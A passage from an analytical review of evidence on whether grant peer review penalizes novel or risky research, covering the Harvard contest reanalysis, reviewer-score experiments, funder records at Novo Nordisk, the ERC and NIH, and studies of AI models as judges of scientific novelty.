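An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), helps to separate the two. It measured novelty as the raw share of new keyword pairs, which ranged from 0 to 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The published paper used percentile ranks, which have a standard deviation of 0.29. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its novelty measure puts the estimates on the same scale.

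| Proposals | Adjusted for | Version | Points lost per standard deviation of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 (probably) | Nothing | 2016 | 0.07 |
| All 150 | Nothing | 2012 | 0.17 |
| All 150 | Number of keywords, reviewer | 2012 | 0.24 |
| About 49 from Harvard | Number of keywords, reviewer | 2012 | 0.37 |
| About 49 from Harvard | Full set of controls | 2016 | 0.77 |

Every estimate is negative, which is some evidence that the penalty is real, but the largest is about eleven times the smallest. By contrast, the effect of distance was about 0.25 points per standard deviation in both versions, after adjusting for the proposal and the reviewer.

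Adjusting for the number of keywords is reasonable. Proposals with more keywords scored higher and also tended to contain more new pairs, so leaving the number out hides part of the penalty. The last step in the table, from 0.37 to 0.77, is harder to justify. The increase doesn't seem to come from the applicants' publication records, because adding 27 measures of those records in 2012 barely changed the estimate. Adjusting for topic also made little difference when the researchers used all 150 proposals. The estimate doubled only when they applied the full set of controls to the small Harvard group.

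In 2012 the researchers translated their preferred estimate, 0.24 points, into ranks. If a proposal became one standard deviation more novel, it would drop 6.8 places out of 150 on average, or 4.5 percentile points. Eight of the top ten would lose at least one place. A proposal in the middle of the field, where scores are crowded, would drop about 7 percentile points. By the same method, the 0.77 points implied by the published estimate would lower that proposal by about 20 percentile points.

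The smaller figure is modest compared with the effect of which reviewers a proposal happens to get. Guinan and colleagues calculated that if three randomly chosen reviewers picked the top 10% of entries, the proposal ranked fifth across all reviewers would win only 56% of the time.

### Do the controls work?

Boudreau and colleagues give several arguments for their controls, including that the controls explain almost as much of the variation in scores as a model with a separate term for every proposal, so unmeasured differences in quality could explain little more. The R² (the share of variation a model explains) is 0.43 with the controls and 0.48 with the separate terms.

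But much of that fit comes from knowing who the reviewer was. In the 2012 version, a model of the same 689 scores with only the reviewer, the novelty measure and the number of keywords reached 0.30. The full controls raised this to 0.43, and separate terms for every proposal would raise it to 0.48. The full controls therefore left out nearly a third of what differences between proposals could explain.

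The 2012 paper made a similar argument with the 27 measures of authors' publication records. Together with novelty, they accounted for 71% of the variation that differences between proposals could explain. But there were only about 49 proposals. Each reviewer saw only one of the ten batches, so adjusting for reviewers also removes the differences between batches. If the Harvard proposals were spread over all ten, about 39 independent differences remain. Twenty-seven columns of random numbers would be expected to explain 27/39 of that variation, or 69%.

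The researchers also point out that the effect of distance stays about the same whether they use the controls or a separate term for every proposal. But in the 2012 analysis of all 150 proposals, the coefficient on distance was 3.44 with almost no controls and 3.71 with a separate term for every proposal. Because the estimate for distance changes little even without most of the controls, its stability is little evidence of whether they fix the estimate for novelty.

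Their best argument is that, when they tried every combination of controls, adding more generally made the penalty larger. For example, adding further measures of the proposal author's record to the main model changed the estimate from −2.67 to −3.10. If unmeasured differences between proposals resemble the measured ones, the true penalty could be larger than estimated.

That is a big assumption here, because the controls mostly describe the author and the text's format, while the main worry is whether the idea was any good. Some of the coefficients are also hard to believe as general rules about grant proposals. An introductory section goes with a gain of 1.85 points, and each figure with a loss of 1.12. With so few proposals, the model may be fitting the quirks of particular documents.

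The standard error of 0.64 may be too small as well. The 14 or so scores for one proposal are not 14 independent pieces of evidence about novelty, because anything unusual about the proposal affects them all. The published standard errors allow for some kinds of irregular error, but Boudreau and colleagues do not describe grouping the scores by proposal. If two scores for the same proposal still have a correlation of 0.1 after all the adjustments, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

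$$\sqrt{1 + (14.2 - 1)\times 0.1} \approx 1.5.$$

The plausible range for the penalty would then be about 0.8 to 4.6 points, which would still exclude zero but include both mild and very large penalties.

### Why the researchers blame the limits of expertise

Boudreau and colleagues favor the explanation based on how experts think, which they call bounded rationality. In their account, specialists notice more flaws in familiar work, and all reviewers misjudge ideas that don't fit what they know. This explains both main results, but the theory is flexible enough that it could also have explained higher scores from specialists, on the grounds that they notice more merits.

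The case therefore rests largely on ruling out other explanations. To test for self-interest, the researchers checked whether specialists penalized novelty more than others did. They found no significant sign of this, and the effect of distance did not vary with seniority or gender. But the test is weak, because the estimated interaction between expertise and novelty was −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06, which is consistent with a difference of about two points in either direction.

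One result in the 2012 version may even point toward self-interest. The paper describes heavily published reviewers as harsher on novelty in general but slightly more lenient when the proposal was close to their own work. The signs of the coefficients instead imply that these reviewers were hardest on novel proposals close to their own work. The effect is small, about a tenth of a point for 100 extra publications and a typical increase in novelty, and the published paper omits it.

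Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. Boudreau and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that novel work is simply harder to judge. But if reviewers give less weight to impressions they are unsure of, much of their disagreement would not show in their scores.

Concern about feasibility explains less than a quarter of the estimated penalty. Reviewers also rated how likely each project was to be feasible, and adjusting for this rating reduced the 2012 coefficient by 23%, from −2.21 to −1.70. However, a feasible project can still produce a dull or negative result, and reviewers did not rate that risk separately.

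Boudreau and colleagues accept that novel work may have lower returns on average. They cite Lee Fleming's study of patents, which found that new combinations succeed less often on average but have more variable results, including more breakthroughs. Reviewers who know this from experience would be right to give novel proposals lower scores for expected impact. Boudreau and colleagues reply that if scores reflected the true prospects of novel work, they would vary more for novel proposals, and they don't. But reviewers can agree on a project's expected impact, and so give it similar scores, even when its possible outcomes vary widely.

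The contest also differed from ordinary grant review in ways that could have made the penalty larger or smaller. The organizers asked for new ideas and acknowledged in 2012 that this may have made reviewers more receptive to them. But many entrants were amateurs or students, and an amateur may be the first to combine two keywords because specialists know they don't belong together. Because entries were anonymous, scientists with odd ideas also got no credit for past successes.

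### Closeness at other funders

Specialists are not always harsher. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li studied almost 100,000 applications to NIH and found that reviewers favored applicants whose work was close to their own. She counted a reviewer as close if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years.

Better scientists get more citations, so Li needed a way to separate closeness from quality. NIH panels have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of panelists but by different numbers of permanent members. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%.

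These reviewers were also better at recognizing good work. Li measured the quality of applications, including rejected ones, by finding articles that the applicants published on the same topic soon afterward, since NIH applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose. Panels with close reviewers were more likely to fund applications whose related articles later earned many citations. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. The published version of her study, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

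The Harvard study measured how close a reviewer was to the content of an anonymous proposal, while the NIH study measured how close a reviewer was to the named applicant. NIH reviewers also meet, so a specialist can argue for a proposal. A reviewer could easily be strict about the details of work in their own area and still want that area, or a colleague they respect, to get the money.

A later study suggests that panel meetings are not the whole explanation. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, adapted the Harvard measure of distance to 5,769 proposals at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, using a language model to compare each proposal with the reviewer's publications. In the scores reviewers gave on their own, before any meeting, specialists were slightly more generous. The closest quarter of reviewers averaged 2.85 and the others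 3.01, on a scale of five groups where 1 is best.

This is only a partial check on the Harvard result, because the foundation's staff chose the reviewers and may have assigned the better proposals to specialists. Its reviewers also considered applicants' qualifications, which the Harvard reviewers could not see. Novo Nordisk's applicants sought grants for full research projects, while many of the Harvard entrants were newcomers with a short idea. A specialist may find many more errors than an outsider would in a newcomer's proposal, but few in an experienced colleague's.

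## Experiments on risk, criticism and disagreement among reviewers

In the Harvard contest, reviewers judged alone, and the researchers could not change how novel a proposal was. Later experiments changed what reviewers saw, such as other people's scores or a description of a project's risks. These experiments provide stronger evidence about cause and effect, but they tested the effects of criticism, disagreement and scientific risk, not novelty.

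### Seeing harsher or kinder scores

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments run inside two grant competitions at a US medical school. One was for computational solutions to health problems. It received 47 proposals and paid prizes of up to $1,000. The other was for research on the microbes that live in the human body. It received 50 proposals and offered five grants of up to $50,000. Altogether, 369 reviewers gave 761 scores.

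Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone, on a scale that ran to 8 in one contest and 9 in the other. The screen then showed a range, such as "2–5", that supposedly came from other reviewers, and the reviewer could revise their own score. Lane and colleagues had invented these ranges. In real reviews, harsh scores tend to go to proposals with serious flaws, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers are reacting to the scores or the flaws. A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed a score.

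Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by an average of 0.73 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.46. Lane and colleagues call this asymmetry a negativity bias. Reviewers whose own score fell within the range they were shown barely changed it. The paper emphasizes that reviewers shown lower scores ended up about 1.2 points below those shown higher ones, a gap equal to almost a quarter of the average first score.

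Most of that gap is conformity, which largely cancels out when reviewers are evenly split. Suppose half of a panel scores a proposal high, the other half scores it low, and each half sees the other's scores. The average then changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.461 - 0.726) \approx -0.13.$$

A proposal loses no points if every reviewer gives it the same score, so proposals that reviewers disagree about are at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is small compared with the standard deviation of first scores, which was 1.9 points.

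Even this may be an overestimate, because chance did not fully decide who saw which scores. In the first contest, for example, anyone who gave a 7 or 8 could only see lower scores, and anyone who gave a 1 or 2 could only see higher ones. The fairest comparison is among reviewers who gave middling scores, who could see either. They lowered their scores by 0.67 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.51 after seeing higher ones. The published estimates imply a standard error of about 0.09 for the difference of 0.16, so it could be due to chance. When Lane and colleagues compared reviews by the same person, the asymmetry was larger but less certain.

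In the microbe contest, reviewers also explained why they had or had not changed their scores. When reviewers had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments were about the proposal itself, such as its impact or methods. The share was 74% when they had seen higher scores and 62% when they had seen similar ones, where more reviewers just said that they trusted their own judgment or agreed with the others. One reviewer who had given a 5 was shown scores from 1 to 3, lowered the score to 3, and complained that the applicants had not dealt with a confounding factor.

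That flaw may well have been real, in which case finding it made the reviewer's assessment more accurate. But the scores that prompted the search were made up, so they could have prompted reviewers to look for flaws in any proposal. Higher scores did not prompt a similar search for overlooked strengths. The reviewers' comments are weaker evidence than their scores, however, because people who have changed their minds may invent reasons afterward.

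Lane and colleagues did not test whether this hurts novel proposals more than others. They use "conservative" to mean preferring projects with few weaknesses, and they note that they did not measure risk directly or follow the projects' long-term results. Their finding implies a novelty penalty only if reviewers criticize novel proposals more or disagree about them more.

### Trading a higher average for more disagreement

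In *Choose Your Moments*, the economists Richard Carson, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jeffrey Shrader asked scientists how they would use reviewers' scores to choose projects. They invited biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants, and about 9% completed the study. In the main experiment, 313 scientists each ranked the projects within four sets of four real NIH projects. For each project, they saw the title, 30 invented reviewer scores and a summary of the scores' average and spread, and they could open the abstract.

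Carson and colleagues built the scores from 54 combinations of average and spread so they could measure how much scientists care about reviewer disagreement when the average stays the same. If scientists agreed with NIH's practice of ranking by the average, the spread would not affect their choices.

It did make a difference. The scientists would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. This gives a simple rule for ranking proposals:

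$$\text{value} = \text{average} + 0.1 \times \text{variance}.$$

In the earlier example of averaging, proposal A got 7 from all five reviewers and beat proposal B, which got 10, 10, 4, 4 and 4. B's scores have a variance of 8.64, so this rule raises its value from 6.4 to about 7.3, ahead of A. The example used a ten-point scale and the experiment used a nine-point one, but the calculation shows that a slight preference for disagreement can reverse a decision when reviewers are deeply divided.

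For most proposals, the average score still matters much more than the variance. A project whose average was one standard deviation higher was 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while the same increase in variance added only 1.8 points. Carson and colleagues also report that scientists did not favor projects whose scores formed two separate clusters, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a preference for or against such projects.

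Scientists valued disagreement among reviewers more when a project was close to their own research, and those far from the topic gave disagreement almost no weight. The Harvard specialists gave lower scores to proposals on their own subject, so a specialist can score proposals harshly and still be willing to back a project that divides other reviewers. Carson and colleagues also found no sign that the scientists gave bad scores more weight than good ones. Replacing a middling score with the worst possible one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best possible one helped. The negativity bias may therefore appear when people defend or revise their own scores, but not when they weigh a list of other people's scores.

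A separate group of 250 scientists chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop projects that reviewers disagreed about. When a budget increase let them add a project instead, disagreement had no clear effect on their choice. Budget cuts may therefore hurt divisive projects more than budget increases help them.

These hypothetical choices can't show whether divisive projects produce better science, but they do show that many scientists who win NIH grants would not rank projects by average score alone. A funder that wanted to follow their preferences would need enough reviewers to measure disagreement, because with only three, much of the apparent disagreement would be chance. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of the variance is as large as the variance itself with three scores, and about a quarter as large with 30.

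Rewarding disagreement might not help novel proposals, since Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about them than about other proposals. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) cites a similar result from 49 journals, where reviewers disagreed roughly as much at every level of novelty.

### Adding risk to an equally novel project

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave 605 experienced grant reviewers short summaries of an imaginary project, like those an assigned reviewer presents to an NIH panel. Each reviewer scored a version with no apparent weaknesses and one of three riskier versions, in which the lead scientist was inexperienced, the research plan was risky, or both. In the risky plan, side effects found in the first part could make the rest of the project impossible.

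All the versions described the hypotheses as highly novel, so differences in stated novelty can't explain the differences in scores. This makes the experiment a useful test of whether reviewers penalize scientific risk separately from novelty.

When the proposal had an inexperienced leader, 65% of reviewers scored it worse than they scored the version without weaknesses. The figure was 79% for a risky plan and 88% for both problems together. Gallo and Schmaling also report that these risks multiplied the odds of a worse score by 15 to 36, but those figures are hard to interpret because their model adjusts for reviewers' scores on five separate criteria, and the added risks affected some of those scores too.

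Reviewers also gave the research environment lower marks in the riskier versions, although its description was the same. They still rated the project's innovation about as highly, but innovation seemed to count for less in the overall score. A one-point worse innovation score roughly doubled the odds of a worse overall score in the version without weaknesses, but had no clear effect in the version with a risky plan.

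Gallo and Schmaling conclude that reviewers pay more attention to risks than to strengths. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because it varied only the risks. A fair comparison would also need versions with more and less impressive strengths. They also acknowledge an imbalance in the text, which explained how the plan could fail but described the project's high potential only vaguely. Reviewers who give more weight to specific information are not necessarily biased. They may also have been right to lower their scores, since a plan that can fail at the first step is worth less than an otherwise identical one that can't.

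Scores for the riskier versions were more spread out. This may be partly because the version without weaknesses scored near the top of the scale, where there is little room to disagree. But if risk itself divides reviewers, counting disagreement in a proposal's favor would help risky projects, even if it did nothing for novel ones.

The version without weaknesses did very well despite its highly novel hypotheses, so reviewers evidently don't object to novelty when a colleague describes it approvingly. But the experiment had no conventional version for comparison, and one might have scored even higher. The experiment also didn't ask reviewers to decide for themselves whether an unusual idea makes sense, as they must when they read a full proposal.

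### Asking for value and probability separately

The reviewers in Gallo and Schmaling's study gave an overall score without saying how likely they thought the project was to succeed. Having reviewers rate value and probability of success separately could show whether they mark down risky projects more than their own estimates justify.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* describes a small 2023 pilot of this idea. Twenty experts each reviewed one of five life science proposals. They estimated the probability that each of two milestones would succeed, and its scientific and social impact if it did. Leaving aside complaints about the unusually brief proposals, about two thirds liked the process or thought it worth pursuing. One said that people who think a project is unlikely to succeed often rate its impact lower too, which the form is meant to prevent. But the pilot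 had no control group, so it can't show whether the form changed anyone's judgment.

A larger trial at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, does include a comparison. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a plan for 532 reviews of 133 proposals. For each proposal, three reviewers use a funder's standard form. A fourth first lists the project's possible outcomes and gives each a value from 0 to 10 and a probability, then fills in the standard form and can no longer change the earlier answers.

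Each of these 133 reviewers therefore gives both an expected value and an ordinary grade for the same proposal. Lower grades for projects with long odds than for safer ones with the same expected value would be evidence of risk aversion. But the value scale stops at 10, so scores may still understate the value of breakthroughs. The American pilot used an exponential scale for impact, partly to avoid penalizing risky projects in this way.

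The assignment of reviewers is a bigger problem. The first three reviewers to join get the standard form and the last gets the new one, so the two groups may differ in more than the form. The last to join might be busier, for example, or less expert if the funder had trouble finding someone. Bento also plans to compare which proposals would be funded under each form, averaging three reviewers for the standard form but using only one for the new form. One person's ranking is noisier than an average of three, so the two lists would differ even if the new form had no effect.

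The trial was due to finish collecting data in December 2025. Its registry entry lists no results, and none appear to have been published elsewhere by December 2026.

Franzoni (2025), *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, is another registered trial that could help explain why specialists at Harvard gave lower scores. It randomly assigns reviewers a proposal close to or far from their own expertise, then compares their predictions with the project's actual publications, citations and other results. If specialists predict more accurately, their lower scores may reflect better knowledge. This trial has not reported results either.

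### How people and AI systems judge new ideas

Experiments have not yet settled whether scientists dislike novel ideas or just think them less likely to work. The best recent evidence comes from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), in which Bao, Wu and colleagues had AI systems propose hypotheses about questions from recent papers, then asked the scientists who wrote those papers to rate them. More than 5,000 scientists gave about 25,000 sets of ratings, covering each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it.

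Probability had about two and a half times as much influence on willingness as novelty did. Bao and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. But preferring ideas that are more likely to be true is not by itself risk aversion, because a higher chance of success also raises an idea's expected value. Scientists also tended to prefer the more novel of two hypotheses when they thought both were equally probable and feasible.

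The scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more probable. People who value novelty can therefore still prefer familiar ideas because they think those ideas are more likely to be true. The scientists might behave differently as grant reviewers, since here they were choosing work for themselves and did not have to answer for someone else's failure.

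AI systems could in principle review proposals without a human reviewer's rivalries or fear of blame. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI scores match those of experts, and older systems did badly on novelty. In the study by Bao and colleagues, three AI models released in 2025 rated almost every hypothesis as fairly good, while scientists were harsh on weak ones. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The two models that compared AI hypotheses with the authors' own rated the AI ones more novel, by more than two points out of nine in one case. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) also found that experts and AI judges disagreed strongly about which research questions were less obvious. Pairs of experts agreed 60% of the time, but agreement between experts and AI judges fell as low as 22%.

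Newer systems do much better. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several AI models scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and the scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59. The model also matched the experts on novelty, and fell short only on scientific soundness.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports similar figures for 50 AI-generated proposals. Two experts had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. This comparison flatters the AI judges a little, because averaging two people's scores removes some noise. A third expert who agreed with each of the others at 0.56 would have a correlation with their average of

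$$\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{(1+0.56)/2}} \approx 0.63.$$

Real grant applications are a harder test. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six AI models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model's rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with members of the final panels was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members. To protect confidentiality, they used only small and medium-sized models that could run offline. They also gave the models only two sections of each application. Today's strongest models would probably do better.

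Agreement with experts is also an odd goal if experts are too conservative, because an AI system that matched them perfectly would give novel proposals the same low scores. None of these studies checked whether AI systems give lower overall scores to more novel proposals when other features are equal. The question already matters in practice. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the Spanish funder La Caixa uses AI models to pick out its weakest applications. Two people quickly check each one, and La Caixa rejects it without a full review if both agree with the AI.

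### From scores to awards

Of the experiments that varied what reviewers saw about scores or risks, only those by Lane and colleagues took place in competitions for real money. To estimate the effect on winners, Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews in which the invented range of scores shown to the reviewer happened to match the real average of the other reviewers' scores. After seeing the range, reviewers lowered 40 scores, raised 14 and left the rest unchanged. In a ranking based on the revised scores, four of the ten winners in one contest and two of the five in the other would have lost their places.

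These are large changes, but the calculation uses only about two scores per proposal, so a single revision could move a proposal far up or down the ranking. Some winners would have changed even if reviewers had reacted equally to praise and criticism. Lane and colleagues also do not report whether the proposals that lost out were riskier or more novel than their replacements.

Criticism may matter less in an ordinary panel. Gallo and Schmaling cite earlier research in which assigned reviewers barely changed their scores after discussion. But a colleague at a meeting can give reasons for a low score, which may be more persuasive than a score shown on a screen without reasons.

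Carson and colleagues estimated how awards would change if funders weighed reviewer disagreement the way the scientists in their study did, instead of ranking proposals by average score. They applied those preferences to invented scores and to real scores from earlier experiments, including both of Lane's contests. About 4–6% of funded projects would change, or around 10% using the preferences of scientists close to the topic. In both of Lane's contests, a more divisive proposal would have replaced one just above the funding line.

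The content of a proposal may also have less influence on real awards than it does in these experiments. The Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) describes an experiment in a Dutch competition for early-career grants of €800,000. Half the panelists, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the rest saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full text had no detectable effect on how panelists ranked the applicants. In such a competition, a risk mentioned only in the full proposal may do little to hurt an applicant's chances. But one paragraph is enough to show that an idea is unusual, so panelists could still have penalized novelty.

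## What funders' records show about novel and risky research

Funders' records cover thousands of real decisions about large grants, but researchers can't experiment with those decisions and seldom see the rejected proposals. Most studies therefore rely on a stand-in for the proposal, such as the applicant's earlier papers or the results of an earlier grant. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) explains that even NIH's own staff can't look up how each reviewer scored an old application, because the agency destroys those scores to protect confidentiality.

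### Novel proposals at the Novo Nordisk Foundation

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's records are more revealing because they list reviewers' individual scores separately from the panel's decision. In the working paper *Selecting for novelty* (2026), Feliciani, Christensen, Walsh and Franzoni studied the foundation's calls from 2012 to 2022. They measured novelty by searching the text of the proposals for new phrases, new combinations of ideas, and new subject keywords or pairs of keywords. A keyword counted as new if it entered the official biomedical vocabulary only after the proposal's date. Indexers tend to add a term once its topic has become popular, so the keyword part of the measure picks out ideas that later became popular and misses those that didn't.

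Franzoni and Veugelers report that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar average scores. After the panel meetings, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones in the same call with the same budget and average score. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals overall, so novel proposals' chances were about 7–9% lower in relative terms.

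The comparison holds reviewers' scores constant. Any weakness reviewers saw in a novel proposal was already reflected in its score, and the panel then marked the proposal down further. This is the most direct evidence that panels can penalize novelty.

The panel may still have had a good reason. In the earlier example of discounting, an average impression of 8 from five reviewers meant an estimated quality of 7.5 for a novel proposal and 7.9 for a conventional one. A panel that understood this would rank the conventional proposal higher. When only a fifth of proposals get money, small differences near the top decide which ones do.

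Franzoni and Veugelers suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that panels need to agree and so come to favor proposals that nobody objects to. Researchers could test this by comparing proposals whose scores have the same average and the same spread. If the penalty then disappeared, panels would be reacting to controversy. If it remained, the more likely cause would be novelty itself or something closely tied to it.

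The gap is also small enough for chance to matter. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj had 5,769 proposals from the same foundation for their study of reviewers' expertise. With a sample of that size, half of it novel, the standard error of the difference in funding rates would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.214 \times 0.786}{2885}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 percentage points. Adjusting for scores would make the estimate somewhat more precise, but a gap of 1.5 to 2 points would still not be far from what chance could produce.

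The review procedure also varied between calls. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's guidelines for committee members, some rounds have two stages, and in others outside experts may review applications before the committee decides. An average across all calls could hide a large penalty that exists under one procedure but not another.

This result may be compatible with the Harvard contest, where individual reviewers gave novel ideas lower scores. The Harvard penalty was close to zero until Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the author and the text. If the similar scores at Novo Nordisk are unadjusted averages, individual reviewers at the two institutions may have behaved similarly.

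### Applicants with novel track records

Studies of other funders look at what applicants had published before. The largest, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), covers the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007 to back "high risk/high gain" research with five-year grants of up to €2.5 million. By 2013 the ERC had received about 43,000 applications and funded about 4,400. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan checked whether applicants had published highly novel papers, judging novelty by whether a paper cited journals that had never been cited together before. They also recorded which applicants had a paper among the 1% most cited in its field, to compare scientists with similar success.

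Applicants with a record of novel research were less likely to win a grant. The penalty was larger and statistically clearer for early-career applicants than for established ones, and it also applied to scientists with a top-cited paper. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), adds that the penalty was stronger outside the top host institutions. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, early-career applicants at top institutions did not face it. Veugelers and her co-authors also cite a Japanese study by Wang, Lee and Walsh, in which competitive grants favored novel work by senior researchers and men over novel work by juniors and women.

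Panels apparently accept unusual work more readily from people they have reason to trust. This may be snobbery, but a careful reviewer would do something similar, because a long record or a strong institution is extra evidence of quality when a novel proposal is hard to judge. With that evidence, she has less reason to discount her impression of the idea.

Another possibility is that panels never noticed the novelty. An average member of an ERC panel for early-career grants looks at more than 100 proposals per call, and a quick way to screen them is to check where applicants have published and how often their work has been cited. Earlier research by the same three authors found that novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and take longer to collect citations. A panel that relied on these measures would mark down novel scientists even if it had nothing against novelty. Young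 scientists would be hit hardest, because their papers have had the least time to gather citations. Science|Business's news report on the study, *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back “high risk” proposals*, emphasized such shortcuts. Adjusting for top-cited papers removes only part of this problem, because most applicants have none.

The measure of novelty is a bigger weakness. When Bornmann and colleagues compared it with experts' judgments, the two mostly did not match. Random errors in a measure usually make a real penalty look smaller than it is, but this measure may also pick up interdisciplinary work, since scientists who cross fields cite unusual pairs of journals. Most of the ERC's 25 panels each covered one discipline. In a study of more than 18,000 Australian proposals, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua found that more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded. Some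 of the ERC's apparent penalty for novelty could therefore be a penalty for proposals that did not fit within one panel.

The 2022 version of the paper presented the finding as a penalty for risk, using novelty as a proxy. The 2025 title and abstract refer to novelty instead. The new wording fits the data better, because the study did not measure how uncertain the proposed projects were, or even how novel they were.

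A defense of the ERC in Science|Business argues that its panels pick promising projects and creative researchers, who then perform well compared with the wider research community. One of its examples is the Quantum Internet Alliance, which ERC grantees started and which is building a prototype quantum network. But the winners' good results don't show that the panels chose well, since some rejected applicants might have done as well or better with the same money. In interview studies from the ERC's early years, Laudel and Gläser concluded that the ERC made excellent research possible, while Luukkonen, who talked to panel members and chairs, thought that peer review somewhat held back truly innovative work.

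#### Smaller programs in Switzerland and France

Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin found a similar pattern in Sinergia, a Swiss program for collaborative and interdisciplinary research. Scientists with a novel record were more likely to apply but less likely to win. According to their summary in Research Professional News, the data cover 255 applications by 775 applicants between 2008 and 2012, and the program funded 114 of those applications. They counted a scientist as novel if he or she had published at least one paper citing a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, provided that at least ten other papers later cited the same pair. This condition excludes merely random pairings, but it relies on hindsight, since a panel could not always have known which pairings later papers would reuse.

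The 775 applicants shared only 255 decisions, so the study can detect only a large difference. If half of the applications were novel, their success rate would have to differ from that of the rest by about 12 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The French evidence is weaker. Lanoë (2019) studied programs of the ANR, France's national research funder, that aimed at new areas between 2005 and 2009. He measured novelty by unusual combinations of keywords in applicants' papers from the previous three years. Novel scientists were again more likely to apply. Franzoni and Veugelers report in the text of their review that these scientists were not more likely to win funding, but in their summary table that they were less likely to. Veugelers and colleagues describe a related paper by Carayol and Lanoë as finding that novel scientists were not more likely to win. The safest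 reading is that programs meant for new areas did not favor novel scientists.

The higher application rates alone could produce an apparent penalty. Suppose a panel funds anyone who ranks in the top 5% of scientists. If the best 10% of conventional scientists apply, half of the applicants win. If novel scientists are just as good but the best 20% of them apply, only a quarter win, even though the panel held both groups to the same standard. Adjusting for applicants' publications helps only to the extent that publications reflect what the panel was looking for.

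#### What applicants do after a rejection

Veugelers and colleagues also followed ERC applicants' later papers, comparing changes in novelty between winners and applicants rejected at the second stage. The grant made no clear difference for established scientists. Early-career winners produced more novel work than the rejected applicants, but partly because those applicants cut back on novel work.

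Comparing changes in the two groups can mislead. Suppose 20% of each group published novel papers before applying, and afterward the share stays at 20% among the winners but falls to 15% among the losers. The grant then seems to have raised novelty by 5 percentage points, although the winners' share did not change.

The authors cautiously interpret the decline as a sign that applicants learned novelty is not rewarded. Franzoni and Veugelers note that it occurred among rejected applicants who could still apply again, which fits this interpretation. But these young scientists had also missed out on up to €1.5 million, and some may have turned to safer topics because they could no longer afford anything else. Either way, a rejection may reduce the supply of novel proposals in later rounds, and comparing scores within one round would not reveal this.

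### The age of ideas at NIH

In a 2020 study, Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya (who became NIH's director in 2025) measured the age of ideas in NIH-funded research. They dated the keywords in biomedical papers from 1970 to 2006 and checked which papers acknowledged NIH support. According to Franzoni and Veugelers' summary, NIH was most likely to support work on ideas that were 7 to 10 years old, and over several decades it had become less likely to fund the newest ideas.

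Part of this delay is unavoidable, even though the pattern looks like caution. If a scientist spends two years on preliminary work, one year getting a grant and three more years producing a paper, the idea is six years old when the paper appears, even if every reviewer supported it. Work that needs no new grant can appear sooner. The study starts from published papers, so it can't show whether NIH rejected proposals about the newest ideas or never received them. Publication lags alone would not explain the decline over time unless they also grew.

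### Risk and grant renewals at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt tried to separate scientific risk from novelty. They studied R01 grants, NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory, whose holders can compete for a renewal when the funding ends. Their data cover 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, where a cycle is one period of funding for one investigator. NIH renewed about 45% of them. Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the investigator's age, degree, gender, citations and earlier funding, and for the institution's NIH funding, the panel and the year.

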